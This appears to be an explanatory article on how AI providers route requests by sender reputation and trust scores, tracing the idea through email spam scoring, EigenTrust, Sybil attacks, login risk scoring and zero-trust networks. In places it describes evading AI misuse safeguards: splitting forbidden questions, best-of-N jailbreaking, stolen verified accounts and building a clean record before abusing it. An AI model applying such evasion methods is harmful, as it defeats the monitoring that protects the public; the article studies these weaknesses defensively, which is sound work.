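# Risk-based routing of AI requests by sender reputation

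## How a request is routed by who sends it

Risk-based routing by sender reputation handles an AI request according to who sent it as well as what it says. The sender may be a person, a company, a program or another AI agent. The provider uses the sender's identity, past behaviour and any warning signs to estimate how safely that sender will use an answer, then picks the model, safeguards and tools for the request. Email services were ranking senders by their past mail in the 2000s. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now use the approach mainly for requests about cybersecurity and biology.

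Much of the work in those fields is dual use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that may come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who wants to exploit them. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the harm in such a request depends on who makes it and why. A filter that checks only the text will therefore block some defenders and help some attackers. Attackers can also split a forbidden question into a series of ordinary ones. Clues in the conversation help little because the user writes them, and anyone can claim to work for a security firm. An identity check or a professional certificate is harder to fake.

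### From attribution to route

Suppose three senders submit the same file with the request "find vulnerabilities in this code". The first is an anonymous account opened this morning. The second is a security firm whose identity the provider has verified. The third is an account several years old that in the past week has repeatedly set off the provider's monitors, which are automated classifiers that check requests or answers for signs of misuse.

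The first step in routing a request is to identify its sender. A login or an API key (the credential a program presents when it calls a model) identifies an account or an organisation. But when a company builds a product on the model, thousands of customers may share one key, so the key doesn't show which of them sent the request. OpenAI's developer guide therefore recommends that the company send a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, with every request. This lets OpenAI block one person, when otherwise the whole organisation could lose access because of a few bad users. The company also has to keep blocked people from coming back under a new account.

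Next the provider gathers signals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals fewer blocks. When reviewing applicants, the company considers what they do, whether it can confirm their identity, and whom the work ultimately serves. The security firm has answered such questions. For the flagged account, the useful signals are in its behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists usage above the expected volume, abrupt changes in activity and a change of ownership. The provider has almost no evidence about the anonymous account, good or bad.

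The provider then combines the signals into a trust score, a number or level that estimates how safely the sender will use access. A risk score is the same estimate reversed, and reputation is the part based on past behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports that the company uses many signals and thresholds that vary between products, but it doesn't give weights or cut-offs. Suppose the estimated chance of misuse is 0.1% for the security firm, 2% for the anonymous account and 15% for the flagged one.

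Finally, the system compares the estimate with a threshold and selects a route, which is how it will handle the request. Anthropic lets every user of its general models look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, so the anonymous account would probably get an answer. If that account then asked for a test of whether a flaw is exploitable, a classifier might intervene, while the security firm could continue within the limits of its approval.

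### Checks on a message and checks on an account

A message-level check is a decision about one request or answer, based on its content. OpenAI's misuse monitoring for GPT-6 Astra has two tiers of these checks. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology or cybersecurity. A slower model, trained for safety reasoning, then assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can instead hand a flagged query to another model, Opus 4.8, and that this happens in under 5% of sessions by Anthropic's figures.

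An account-level check applies to everything an account sends, based on the account's record. According to OpenAI's help pages in June 2026, a high volume of risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology might lead to extra checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject. A flagged sender could then wait longer even for a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. The checks ended when recent activity looked normal again, but new flags extended them.

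Message-level flags become part of the account's record, and message-level checks still apply to accounts with a good record. OpenAI warns approved security professionals that the surrounding system may still block their requests and that the model itself may refuse them.

### The possible routes

Between full access and a ban, a provider has several options, and it can combine them. Each takes something different from the sender.

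- A weaker model still answers, but with less skill. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described monitors that sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. When the switch covers a whole account, harmless work gets the weaker model too.
- A stricter refusal boundary keeps the same model and moves the line between what it answers and what it declines. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second boundary for higher-risk accounts, which rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard one allows. The sender keeps the model's full strength for other work.
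- Stricter monitors cost the sender speed and some privacy. OpenAI may hold back an answer until a check finishes, and for high-risk users its monitors read more of the surrounding context, as it explains in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Fewer tools, or a sandbox, limit what an AI agent can do. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, networks and tools within the agent's reach. The agent could still describe a flaw in the file but could not try it on a live server. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* leaves this to the customer: approval for a model does not configure the tools or the environment around it.
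- Rate limits take away scale. A sender can examine one program but not ten thousand in an afternoon. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders an advantage in access to AI, counts limits on less trusted users among the controls that already exist.
- Human review costs time, and it means that a person may read the conversation. OpenAI uses reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it.
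- Suspension removes access altogether. On OpenAI's API a cybersecurity suspension can last seven days unless an appeal succeeds sooner. A permanent ban can extend to the same person's other accounts.

OpenAI may also prompt a flagged user to apply for a trusted access programme, in which the provider checks applicants and gives those it approves fewer refusals or stronger models. This gives legitimate users a way to leave the stricter routes.

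Some of these routes look like ordinary cost-saving. Many AI services send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model, regardless of the sender's trustworthiness, and a sender who pays for the larger model can usually have it. Safety routing deliberately withholds the capability, even from someone willing to pay. In OpenAI's June 2026 design, while a safety check delayed an answer, the user could retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not use those checks. Safety routing caused the delay, but the user chose whether to trade quality for speed.

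### The threshold

The simplest rule for choosing between full access and refusal comes from decision theory. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle: given the probability of each possibility and the cost of each mistake, choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a request is a misuse, B the benefit of a legitimate use and H the harm of a misuse. Refusal produces neither benefit nor harm, so its value is zero. The average value of full access is

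(1 − p) × B − p × H

This is above zero when p × (B + H) is less than B, so the provider should give full access when

p < B / (B + H)

With B = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 1%. At that level, 99 legitimate uses bring a total benefit of 99 and one misuse does harm of 99, so the provider breaks even. The security firm passes at 0.1%. The anonymous account fails at 2%, although 98 of every 100 senders like it mean no harm. Those 98 are false positives, legitimate senders whom the system treats as dangerous. The provider accepts these errors because treating all 100 senders as dangerous avoids harm of 198 and gives up a benefit of 98.

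Each capability has its own threshold, so requests with the same score can be routed differently. In the table below, the benefit stays at 1 and only the harm changes. The numbers are again illustrative.

| What the sender wants | Harm of a misuse | Threshold | Firm (0.1%) | Anonymous (2%) | Flagged (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of common coding mistakes | 4 | 20% | yes | yes | yes |
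| A working exploit for one flaw | 99 | 1% | yes | no | no |
| An unattended attack on a hardened system | 9,999 | 0.01% | no | no | no |

OpenAI's own tests show a similar pattern. Under standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, code that shows a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, an access tier for verified defenders, it completed 92%. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with that access. By November, OpenAI had reserved reduced refusals on Astra for a higher tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would apply the same idea to whole models. Small teaching models would stay as open as possible, while more capable ones may require registration, identity checks and monitoring.

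For some requests, no score is good enough. Anthropic blocks the development of ransomware, software that locks a victim's data for payment, and senders cannot lift the block themselves through its verification programme. Such work has almost no defensive use, so B and the threshold are both close to zero. For help with a biological weapon, the threshold is close to zero because H is enormous.

A yes-or-no rule also leaves out the routes in between. Suppose a restricted route preserves 80% of the benefit and lets through only 10% of the harm. With B = 1 and H = 99, full access is best when the chance of misuse is below about 0.22%, the restricted route is best between about 0.22% and 7.5%, and refusal is best above that. The security firm gets full access, the anonymous account gets the restricted route, and the flagged account gets a refusal. Intermediate routes thus serve many legitimate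 senders whom a single threshold would turn away.

The calculation depends on H, which nobody can measure for an attack that has not happened. Wybitul suggests that providers try partial rollouts and adjust the thresholds as they learn. He also argues that verification is a clear gain if providers ask for it only where they would otherwise refuse, since a legitimate user can still accept the refusal. Requiring it for answers that are now freely available would add a step for users. He estimates that 0.85% of queries would require verification in the extreme case where it applied to every question about pathogens. The argument assumes that verification deters nearly all attackers, but an attacker who steals a verified account does not need to pass it.

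### Identity, history and intent

In the rule, p is the chance that a given request is a misuse. A provider cannot observe this directly, so it infers what the sender intends now from evidence about who the sender is and what they have done. A single score can hide whether the doubt is about the sender's identity, past behavior or current intent.

Identity is the easiest sender attribute to check. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security researcher recounts how Anthropic's coding tool refused a request, and how the company approved the account for dual-use work a few days after the researcher applied. The work stayed the same, but the account's standing changed. Because someone else may use an approved account, OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to use stronger login protection.

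A sender's history can be misleading. A defender who studies attacks will have many flagged requests, and OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field. A clean record may belong to an honest sender or to an attacker who has not yet sent a harmful request.

A sender's intent can change from one request to the next. The security firm may have permission to test one client's code but not the file it has just uploaded. If the sender's identity is in doubt, the provider can ask for documents, and if its history is in doubt, a reviewer can read the flagged exchanges. When intent is in doubt, the provider needs to ask about the specific job, including whose code it is and who authorised the test.

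### When the provider keeps nothing

A provider can judge a sender's history only if it keeps some record of it. Under zero data retention, which is common among banks, hospitals and other businesses with confidential material, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing automated checks then look at each interaction by itself. OpenAI can still count flags, and it limits access for these customers too when suspicious activity passes a threshold, but nobody can reread earlier requests in light of later ones.

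Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Since June 2026, the company has by default kept requests and answers for its strongest models for 30 days. This default included business customers who previously had zero retention, though Anthropic has since exempted some of them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero retention from the verification programme.

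Both companies have since looked for a way to keep a history without holding it themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions, in storage that the customer controls or encrypts, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the kind of risk. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design in which the customer's own staff review the flags. That suits a bank worried about stolen logins, but it protects less well against a customer that is itself the attacker, because its own staff would review the flags.

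## Sender reputation in email and file sharing, 1997 to 2009

Email providers had to judge unknown senders long before AI companies did. Their first shared tool was the blocklist, a list of the internet addresses (IP addresses) of machines known to send spam. The Realtime Blackhole List, the first in wide use, began in 1997. The receiving server looks up the sending machine's IP address and rejects or filters the message if the address is on the list.

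A blocklist either lists an address or does not, and a listing affects everyone who sends through that address. Blocklists also lag behind spammers, because a newly hijacked home computer is not listed until someone reports it. In 2006, about a fifth of the spam that reached one large spam trap came from addresses on no blocklist.

To keep a record for each sender, a provider needs a name that the sender cannot forge, but anyone can type anything in the "From" line of an email. Two systems addressed this in the mid-2000s. With SPF, the owner of a domain (such as example.com) publishes the addresses of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DomainKeys, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. As eWeek pointed out, these systems identify the sender's domain but don't show whether the mail is worth reading. Spammers adopted them too, which according to eWeek helped receivers, who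 could now attach a bad record to a stable name.

### Gmail's sender scores

Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described how Gmail turned such records into scores. Gmail first identified the sending domain through SPF or DomainKeys. If the domain had published no SPF record, Gmail guessed whether the sending machine belonged to it. According to a summary by Metro (2007), *Gmail's spam filtering*, these methods authenticated 74% of legitimate mail but also about 40% of spam, so a confirmed identity was weak evidence of good behaviour.

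Gmail then gave each sender a score from 0 to 100, where 0 meant that all its mail was spam and 100 that none was. It calculated the score from users' clicks on the spam and not-spam buttons and from its own classifications of the sender's earlier messages. In Metro's example, this account-level check sent mail from senders scoring below 5 to the spam folder and mail from senders scoring above 80 to the inbox. A statistical filter judged the remaining mail at the message level.

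Most senders were easy to classify by reputation. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's finding that spam domains had scores clustered around zero, while most others scored between 90 and 100. The auction site eBay scored 98.2, enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically. Many of the senders in the middle were legitimate businesses with careless mailing practices. Buchheit, who created Gmail, was objecting to a plan by five large American internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. He argued that charities and start-ups that could not pay could earn the same treatment through a good record.

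Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) provides some outside evidence on Gmail's accuracy in this period. It describes a study in which Lyris, an email marketing firm, subscribed to legitimate newsletters and counted how many failed to reach the inbox. Gmail misfiltered 2.97% of them, down from 44% a quarter earlier, while Microsoft's Hotmail misfiltered 18.2%. It is hard to say how much of Gmail's improvement came from its reputation scores, because the 44% was an abnormal spike and the study did not separate the reputation system from Gmail's other filters.

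Taylor was confident that the lowest scores were correct, because users who disagreed would move the messages out of the spam folder and the score would rise. But Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen later acknowledged in *The War Against Spam* that many users rarely check that folder. Since Gmail's own past classifications also counted toward the score, a sender with an undeserved low score could keep it because nobody objected. An AI provider that refuses requests from low-scoring accounts has a similar problem, because it never learns what those senders would have done with an answer.

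Spammers also learned to use other people's reputations. Taylor and colleagues describe programs that opened thousands of accounts at reputable free email services. Signing up required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, so the spammers got people to solve them, some of whom did not know what they were helping with. The spam then arrived with a valid signature from a respected domain. Faced with mass-produced accounts, as AI companies are now, the free services had to start scoring their own users' outgoing mail, which was harder because they often never found out how the recipients had classified it. Wong had listed other tactics in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, including registering an expired domain, which may come with its previous owner's good record.

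By the end of the 2000s, sender scores were standard. Microsoft's *Sender Reputation* documents a version built into its 2007 mail server. According to an industry announcement published in Dark Reading, *MAAWG explains messaging reputation assessment* (2009), most large providers used the technique. Google later showed bulk senders ratings for their own domains and addresses. OnVoard, a marketing software company, reports that Google now plans to retire those ratings because they are slow to reflect changes in behaviour and because reputation is only one of many factors in delivery.

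### The beta reputation score

A plain percentage gives a sender with one good message the same 100% as a sender with a thousand. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online markets that takes the length of the record into account. If a sender has r good acts and s bad acts, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of good behaviour is, given the sender's record. With no record, the curve is flat and its average is 0.50. In effect, every newcomer starts with two imaginary acts, one good and one bad, which real acts gradually outweigh. A sender with seven good acts and one bad act scores 0.80.

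People's behavior can change, so Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before counting each new act, the system multiplies the old totals of r and s by λ. With λ = 1, all past acts keep their full weight, and with λ = 0, only the latest act counts. The table shows one sender under two settings.

| Record | Score, nothing forgotten | Score, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
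| 40 good acts | 0.976 | 0.916 |
| The same, then 1 harmful act | 0.953 | 0.831 |
| The same, then 20 more good acts | 0.968 | 0.906 |

Suppose a provider requires a score of 0.95. Without forgetting, the sender still qualifies after the harmful act. A second harmful act would lower the score to 0.932, but 16 more good acts would bring it back to 0.95. A patient attacker could continue indefinitely, with roughly one harmful act in every twenty. Forgetting makes a harmful act lower the score more, but the score recovers sooner. It also caps the score, so with λ = 0.9, even a sender with a perfect record never rises above 0.917.

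In the earlier example of a working exploit, full access was worthwhile only if the chance of misuse was below 1%. Under the beta formula with nothing forgotten, a sender needs 99 good acts and no bad ones to meet that threshold. With λ = 0.9, the ceiling prevents any sender from meeting it, however long their record. For the unattended attack, where the threshold was 0.01%, a sender would need 9,999 good acts and no bad ones, even with nothing forgotten. An attacker who can easily send harmless requests may be willing to build either record.

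Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by completing honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. These two sellers had good reputations but were not trustworthy. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines trustworthiness as a quality of the person and reputation as what others have come to believe about that quality.

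One partial remedy in the beta system is to give more weight to high-value transactions. If a single harmful act counted as much as 40 ordinary ones, it would return the score of the sender in the table to 0.50. But the penalty comes only after the harm, and only if someone notices it.

A sender can also escape a bad score by opening a new account, which researchers call whitewashing. A new account starts at 0.50, and anyone with more bad acts than good ones scores below that. A sender with three good acts and five bad ones, for example, scores 0.40 and so gains by switching accounts. Jøsang and Ismail left the problem to others and assumed that some authentication system would keep people from changing identity.

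### EigenTrust

In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, users' computers, called peers, downloaded files directly from one another, and no company kept records on the users. Attackers flooded these networks with damaged or mislabelled decoy files. Peers could rate one another, but attackers could submit ratings too.

Jøsang and Ismail had suggested discounting each rating by the record of the person who gave it. Under their formula, a favourable rating from someone with no bad acts counts as almost a full good act if the rater has 1,000 good acts, as 0.63 of one if the rater has five, and as nothing if the rater is a newcomer. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) extended the idea to a whole network, where every rater's standing depends on other raters.

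Each peer starts by counting its satisfactory downloads from every other peer and subtracting the unsatisfactory ones. It replaces negative totals with zero, then divides by the sum, so that all the ratings it gives add up to 1. This prevents an attacker from handing a friend an enormous rating. Write c(i, j) for the rating that peer i gives peer j. The standing t(j) of peer j is then

t(j) = (1 − a) × [c(1, j) × t(1) + c(2, j) × t(2) + …] + a × p(j)

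The part in brackets adds up the ratings that peer j receives, each multiplied by the standing of the peer that gave it. The last part gives a fixed amount of standing to a small set of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. These peers share p equally, everyone else has p = 0, and the constant a sets how much weight this part has. The network recalculates all the standings until they stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

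A network of four members shows what the anchor does. Peter is pre-trusted and Ann is honest. Mallory and Nick are attackers who give each other their full ratings. Peter gives his whole rating to Ann, and she gives 90% of hers to Peter and 10% to Mallory, who has sent her a few good files. With a = 0.1, the two attackers end up with 30% of the standing in the network, because whatever Ann gives Mallory circulates between them. With a = 0.5, they get only 3%, but standing depends mostly on how close each member is to the founders. If Ann gave Mallory nothing, the attackers would have no standing, however highly they rated each other.

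Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with about 60 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of the network consisted of attackers who rated one another highly and uploaded only fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Even with no attackers, 5% of downloads were fake because honest peers sometimes uploaded fake files by mistake.

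In a test with 20 attackers and 53 honest peers, the attackers did the most damage when half of their uploads were genuine, and 28% of all downloads were then fake. Attackers were more efficient when they divided the work. Some uploaded only genuine files, so a record of their own uploads would show nothing harmful, and they passed their standing on to partners who uploaded only fakes. For 500 genuine uploads, such a team caused about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 when every attacker mixed genuine files with fakes.

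The simulations also showed that when peers always chose the most trusted source, one peer, a different one in each run, soon handled most of the traffic, and newcomers could never build a record. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had peers choose sources at random in proportion to their trust scores, with a 10% chance of choosing one with a score of zero.

### Fake identities and fresh starts

Attackers can exploit that 10% allowance with a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Someone can add thousands of peers to the network, use each to send one fake file, and then replace that peer with a new one. These peers also crowd out honest newcomers, who are then hardly ever chosen.

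Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, proved that, except under unrealistic conditions, a network needs a central authority on identity to stop one attacker from posing as many members. As a defence, a network could require each new member to do some work, such as solving a computational puzzle. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member could then pass as a hundred members. Unless the network tests everyone at the same time, the attacker could also solve puzzles one after another and create an unlimited number of identities.

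Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who obtains q identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can obtain more if members do not coordinate when they check newcomers. In a network of 1,000 honest members where 50 vouchers are enough, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of 50 and obtain 20 identities. Douceur concluded that some authority has to certify identities. That authority may not be obvious. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the body that allocates the addresses. At an AI company, checking identity documents serves this purpose.

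When people can easily take new names, honest newcomers are at a disadvantage. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a model in which many players meet in random pairs, occasionally make mistakes, and can change names at will. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. They proved that no other stable arrangement in this model produces significantly more cooperation.

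A player who faces any punishment worse than a newcomer's treatment will return as a newcomer under a new name. If newcomers enjoyed full trust, cheating would therefore carry no lasting penalty. Suppose cheating once gains a player 10, and an established name is worth 1 more per round than a new one. Probation for newcomers must then last at least ten rounds to make cheating unprofitable, and honest newcomers must serve it too.

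The beta score can include such a probation. If each newcomer starts with one imaginary good act and nine imaginary bad ones, the formula becomes (r + 1) / (r + s + 10) and the starting score is 0.10. A sender then gains from a fresh start only if it has more than nine bad acts for every good one. But an honest sender needs 80 good acts to reach 0.90, instead of the eight needed under the original formula.

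A network can shorten the probation by making names harder to replace. The options listed in van Deursen's seminar slides on *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* include charging for an identity and having people commit to one. Charging is simple, but a fee that deters a spammer may also deter a student. Ford and Strauss (2008) argued that disposable names cause the problem and that people can stay anonymous if each has only one name. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends in person receives a single online persona. A banned user could not easily get another persona, but everyone would have to travel to a party.

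### Scores that fake accounts cannot inflate

A network might use a score that fake accounts cannot raise, instead of keeping those accounts out. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric score can meet this requirement. As Traupman explains, a score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so it stays the same when members swap labels. An attacker can copy the whole network using fake accounts that rate each other in the same way. The copy of the most trusted member then has the same score as the original, because the pattern of ratings around each is identical.

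Cheng and Friedman found that scores calculated from one member's point of view can resist attacks that use fake accounts. One way is to treat each rating as a pipe of limited width and measure how much trust can flow from the observer to a stranger. An attacker can connect fake accounts to each other with pipes of any width, but all the trust must first pass through the pipes from honest members to the attacker. If those pipes can carry three units in total, a thousand fake accounts cannot draw more than three. However, two observers may score the same stranger differently, and a newcomer whom nobody has rated receives no trust.

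EigenTrust is asymmetric because it favours the pre-trusted peers, but that is not enough to protect it from fake accounts. In the network of four, Nick could be a fake account that Mallory controls. Mallory would have 4% of the standing without Nick and without rating anyone, but Mallory's own share rises to 16% with Nick. More broadly, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no decentralised system can at once work for every purpose, do without trusted parties and resist Sybil attacks.

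Email and AI providers avoid part of this problem because they observe senders directly, so accounts gain little by praising one another. They are still vulnerable to new accounts and to senders who build a good record and then misbehave. Mutual ratings could matter again where AI agents judge one another.

### What each defence costs

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009) surveyed attacks on reputation systems. An attacker can falsify the opinions a reputation is based on, separate those opinions from the person they describe, or earn a good reputation honestly and then exploit it.

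| Attack | Strongest defence | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts praise each other | Weight ratings by the rater's standing, starting from a trusted set | Newcomers' reports count for little, and one attacker in the trusted set can distort many scores |
| Rivals file false complaints | Let complaints cancel praise but never push a rating below zero, as EigenTrust does | A known cheat looks the same as a stranger |
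| One party runs many accounts | Have a central authority check identities | Users give up privacy, and people without documents may lose access |
| A sender drops a bad record | Start newcomers with a low score | Honest newcomers wait longer for full access |
| A sender hides behind a reputable service | Score each user of the service separately | The service must monitor its own users |
| A sender builds a good record, then abuses it | Check every high-stakes request, whatever the sender's record | Trusted senders still face delays and false positives |

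The first five defences make a sender's record more accurate or harder to escape, but they do little against the last attack, because the record is accurate until the sender begins to misbehave. Kamvar and colleagues describe a peer that answers every hundredth request with a virus and the others with genuine files, and they state that EigenTrust does not address this case. They thought this was tolerable because people mostly used file-sharing networks for music and video, where a bad download wastes a few minutes.

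The beta score of such a peer would settle near 0.99. But if a virus does 10,000 times as much harm as a genuine file does good, the network would be better off without the peer. A provider facing harm on that scale has to inspect the file itself.

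## Risk scores for logins and company networks, 2000 to 2020

Someone who steals an account also takes over its good record. Scores such as the beta score are based on an account's past behavior and don't show who is using it now. Stolen passwords made this a serious problem for websites, because many people reuse passwords and attackers can try those stolen from one site on others.

A website can ask for a second proof of identity at every login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Few people choose this. In January 2018, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. Requiring it from everyone would lock many owners out of their accounts. Google (2019) explained on its security blog why it did not do so, citing an experiment in which 38% of users did not have access to their phone when challenged.

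Risk-based authentication adds an extra check only to logins that look unusual. After someone enters the correct password, the site compares the device, place and time with the account's earlier logins and calculates a risk score. The site lets the person in if the score is low and asks for more proof if it is higher. It can refuse a login with a very high score, but sites seldom do this because an owner refused by mistake would have no way to regain access.

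### A statistical model of the account's owner

*Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) presented the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from LinkedIn. The score divides the likelihood that an attacker would produce a login's observed features by the likelihood that the account's owner would. A higher ratio means a more suspicious login.

The owner's side of the ratio comes from the account's login history. The attacker's side is harder to estimate because a site has few confirmed attacks to learn from. Freeman and colleagues therefore assumed that the features are independent of one another and that attackers do not adapt them to each victim. With two features, the network address and the browser, the score is

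r(1) × s(1) / o(1) × r(2) × s(2) / o(2) × A / L

For each feature, s is the share of all logins on the site that have it, o is the share of the account owner's logins that have it, and r is the estimated chance that a login with it is an attack. A is the share of attacks that target the account, and L is the account's share of legitimate logins.

Suppose an owner logs in from a network that accounts for 80% of their logins and 4% of the site's traffic, so s / o is 0.05. They use their usual browser, which accounts for 90% of their logins and 45% of the site's, so its ratio is 0.5. Together the two features multiply the score by 0.025. A second login to the same account comes from a network with an estimated 0.1% of the owner's logins and 1% of the site's traffic, and from a browser with 2% of the owner's logins and 10% of the site's traffic. These ratios are 10 and 5, so together they multiply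 the score by 50. If r is the same for both logins, the second is 2,000 times as suspicious as the first.

An address that the owner has never used has a share of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues solved this by reserving some probability for unseen addresses, and more of it for those at a familiar internet provider or in a familiar country. In their first version, an address in a new country was still half as likely as a familiar one, which they thought far too lenient, so they increased the penalty.

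They built the login histories from the second half of 2014 and tested the score on logins from the first half of 2015. The test data included about 300,000 legitimate logins, one attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as stolen. They also simulated attackers who had the right password and copied different amounts of the owner's behaviour. The table shows how many attacks the score caught when it also flagged 10% of legitimate logins.

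| Attack | What the attacker imitates | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated script | Nothing | Nearly 100% |
| Simulated botnet | Nothing, but varies addresses and browsers | 99% |
| Simulated, with some research | The owner's country | 99% |
| Simulated phishing | The owner's country and exact browser | 74% |
| Real botnet | Unknown | 95% |
| Real stolen accounts | Unknown | 77% |

A rule that flagged every login from a new country would have caught 99% of the real botnet's attempts but only 7% of the stolen accounts. Those accounts had already got past LinkedIn's defences, which included a country check. Against phishing, most of the score's success came from r, LinkedIn's own record of abusive addresses and browsers. Without r, the share caught fell from 74% to 19%. Attackers could try to corrupt that record by logging in harmlessly from an address for a while before using it in an attack.

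A false positive rate of 10% means that the system flags one in ten legitimate logins. That may be acceptable if the user only has to enter a code, but not if they lose their account.

### Login checks on large sites

Companies using these systems said little about them, so Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2019), in *Is This Really You?*, tested eight large sites from the outside. They invented 28 people, opened 224 accounts for them, and had software imitate ordinary use from Cologne for several weeks. Then they logged in with the correct passwords from other IP addresses, and with different combinations of browser, language, time and screen size.

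GOG.com, a games shop, asked for more proof of identity whenever the IP address changed, even to another one in the same building. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn accepted a new address in Frankfurt but challenged one in Paris. LinkedIn also challenged the Frankfurt address if any other feature of the login changed. Google sent the account owner a warning email for smaller changes and asked for proof only when several features changed or the distance was greater. Steam, Twitch and iCloud never asked for extra proof, even for a login from Oregon.

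Facebook challenged only two accounts, both with 40 to 50 friends and a lot of contact from other users. Wiefling and colleagues suspected that Facebook protected only accounts it considered important. If so, an attacker who knew this could use the challenge to find valuable targets. The researchers also found that Facebook's challenge page showed the owner's full phone number, a flaw Facebook fixed within two days of their report. They could see only the sites' visible reactions, so their account of the scoring is partly guesswork. For example, a site that seemed to do nothing may have alerted its own staff.

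Better evidence on the burden to account owners came from *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022), which applied Freeman's formula to a year of logins by 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company. The company's security team had detected 87 account takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, about one in 144,000. To catch 78% of them, the system would have to challenge a typical owner with 12 earlier logins about once in every six logins. To catch 90%, it would have to challenge that owner at every login. People who logged in less than once a month faced more challenges than daily users, because their browser or address had often changed since their last visit.

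### The trust algorithm in company networks

A stolen login is especially dangerous in a company network that trusts everyone inside it. A zero trust network instead requires separate approval for each request for a file, database or service, wherever the request comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2020, describes this design. A component called the policy engine decides whether to allow a connection, and another component opens or closes it. This separation lets the company end a connection midway if the evidence changes.

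The policy engine reaches its decision with a trust algorithm, which uses five kinds of information:

- The request includes the resource that the person wants and details of the software making the request.
- The subject record covers the identity and privileges of the person or program, and sometimes past behaviour. Because a subject can be a program, companies could later score AI agents in a similar way.
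- The device record shows whether the machine has the latest security updates and whether its software is intact.
- Each resource has minimum requirements, such as a stronger login or a connection from within the country.
- Threat intelligence adds news of current attacks and malicious software.

With fixed criteria, a request must meet every condition, while with a weighted score, each input adds to a confidence level that must exceed a threshold set for that resource. Suppose an employee in human resources asks for a personnel file from a familiar laptop and location, but the laptop lacks the latest update. Fixed criteria that require the update would block the request. A weighted score might let the familiar laptop and location make up for the missing update, or allow the employee to read the file but not change it. The same flexibility could help someone who stole the laptop, because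 its familiarity would raise the score.

The company must also choose whether to judge each request alone or together with the subject's recent history. NIST gives the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the employee's role, so an algorithm that judges them one at a time may not detect the change, while one that uses the history can raise an alert or require another proof of identity. AI providers face the same choice, except where zero data retention leaves them little history to use.

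NIST prefers algorithms that use a subject's history, though these require the company to store a history for every subject. These algorithms would still miss an employee who copies 25 records a day for a rival, since 25 a day is normal.

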